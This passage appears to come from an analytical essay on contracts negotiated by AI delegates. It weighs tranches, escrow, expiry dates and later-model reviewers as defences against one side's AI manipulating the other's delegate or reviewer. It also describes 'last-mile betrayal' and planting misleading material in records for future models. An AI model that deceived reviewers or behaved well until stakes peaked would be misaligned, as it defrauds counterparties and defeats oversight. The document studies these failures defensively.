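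The results from Sadab and colleagues suggest that 3% is a reasonable figure for illustration. In 651 of their games, the holder gave nothing in reply to the first request, but in 159 of those games (24%) it gave something later. A constant chance of about 3% on each of the nine remaining turns would produce the same result. The holders differed widely, though, and a few almost never gave anything.

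A's expected loss depends on how long each change to the terms lasts. Suppose A starts with an even split, and each negotiation carries a 3% chance of a manipulation that reduces its share to 30%. If the parties negotiate once for all 100 units, A has a 3% chance of losing 20, an expected loss of 0.6 units. If they reopen the terms before each of twenty equal tranches, and any change applies to all later tranches, the expected loss rises to about 5.2 units. If each change applies to only one tranche, the expected loss is still 0.6 units, but A is much more likely to lose something than in a single negotiation.

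A can reduce this exposure by letting its reviewer stop deliveries but not change the terms. If B fools that reviewer, the existing deal continues and A is no worse off than it would have been without the review. But if B fools a delegate that can renegotiate, B may get more than the existing deal provides.

Reopening a deal can also help both sides. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a neutral AI then interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both did 87% of the time. People could speak more freely at this stage because the other side could no longer use what they revealed to force a worse price on them.

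The revisions usually left the price unchanged and added terms that the parties had overlooked. Like the programs that renegotiate, this design could recover surplus that two delegates had wasted. But it would not correct A's 30%, because B can reject the revision. And if A let its delegate decide whether to accept a revision, B would have another chance to fool it.

### Matching devices to failures

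The five failures in the table call for different protection.

| Failure | What helps | What does nothing | What can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate makes a single slip | Tranches with a right to stop, or escrow that A can cancel | A bond from B | Escrow that releases everything before anyone checks |
| The delegate has a steady bias | A review by a different model or by people | A review by the same model | Reciprocal concessions that grow at each step |
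| B manipulates the terms | Tranches, with a reviewer B can't talk to | Inspections of whether B performs | A bond that A forfeits if it stops |
| B manipulates the milestones | An expiry date or cap that doesn't depend on them | Escrow that releases on those milestones | A series of clean reports that reassures A's principal |
| B manipulates the reviewer | An expiry date the reviewer can't extend | More tranches under the same reviewer | A reviewer with the power to offer B more |

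A single slip, such as a misread number or an overlooked clause, is the easiest failure to catch because a second attempt, even by the same model, may not repeat it. A right to cancel shortly after signing may be enough to protect against it.

If a delegate has a steady bias, a second negotiation will probably go the same way as the first. If A's delegate gives too much weight to opening offers, a sunset clause may do little good, because B can open the new talks by proposing the old shares. A reviewer could reduce this problem by estimating a fair division before seeing the existing terms. Reciprocal concessions can make a steady bias more harmful, as they did for the delegate that kept doubling its steps.

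If B has manipulated the terms, the devices that guard against breach can harm A. For example, A would lose the bond it posted to show good faith if it stopped the bad deal. The parties could let A keep the bond when it stops a deal after a review, but B may then suspect that A will use reviews to escape a fair bargain. To limit this, they could have A pay a modest exit penalty instead of the full bond.

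To guard against manipulated milestones, A needs both a reviewer to examine the milestones themselves and a limit that applies even if B passes all of them. For example, the agreement might end after five years or once B has received 20 units, whichever comes first.

A manipulated reviewer is harder to guard against, because the reviewer is supposed to catch everyone else's mistakes. B may also behave well until the stakes are highest, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "last-mile betrayal". Equal tranches limit what B can gain this way, because the last one is worth no more than the first. A schedule that starts small, to give A time to find mistakes, is more exposed because its largest tranche comes when the reviewer trusts B most.

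As with inspectors, a second reviewer helps only if it has its own sources, and even then B might find a claim that neither reviewer could check. An expiry date works even if B has convinced everyone, provided deliveries stop until the principal itself decides to continue. Human approval and fixed mandates would complement this.

### Can a later model correct the mistake?

Moorhouse's proposal to let a later AI judge the deal relies on better models catching what earlier ones missed. Liang and Xu's results give some reason to hope they will, since the loss-making contracts disappeared when the strongest models were used.

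Suppose the first review has a 10% chance of noticing A's bad terms, the second 20%, the third 30%, and so on. If the reviews are independent, A's expected loss is about 7.3 units, compared with 13 if the chance stays at 10%. More than half of that loss comes in the first two rounds, before the reviewers have improved much. A could reduce the loss further by making the early tranches small or leaving more time between them.

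But B's delegate will improve too. If A's reviewers and B's methods of deceiving them improve at the same rate, d may stay at 0.1 and the expected loss at 13. If B's methods improve faster, d could fall.

A later reviewer with a complete record of the original talks has one advantage. It would be a model from year ten judging manipulation from year one, which B can't go back and improve. This advantage largely disappears if B can send the reviewer new arguments, or if the review leads to new talks between year-ten delegates. A should therefore keep a full record that B can't alter, and have the reviewer decide before hearing from B again. B could still have planted something in the record to mislead a later model, though it would have had to guess how that model would work.

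A newer model is not always harder to exploit. Sadab and colleagues trained an existing model on 8,000 persuasive conversations that contained almost no refusals. As a holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before the training and 84% after. None of the conversations were designed to weaken it. A different kind of training reduced the share a smaller model gave away from 95% to 1%. A should therefore test each new delegate and reviewer for resistance to manipulation before relying on it, even if the new model is better at everything else.

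The original mistake can also make later ones harder to catch. After four rounds, B has 28 units and A has 12. If both spend their units on computing power to train better models, B can use more than twice as much to train its delegate as A can use to train its reviewer.
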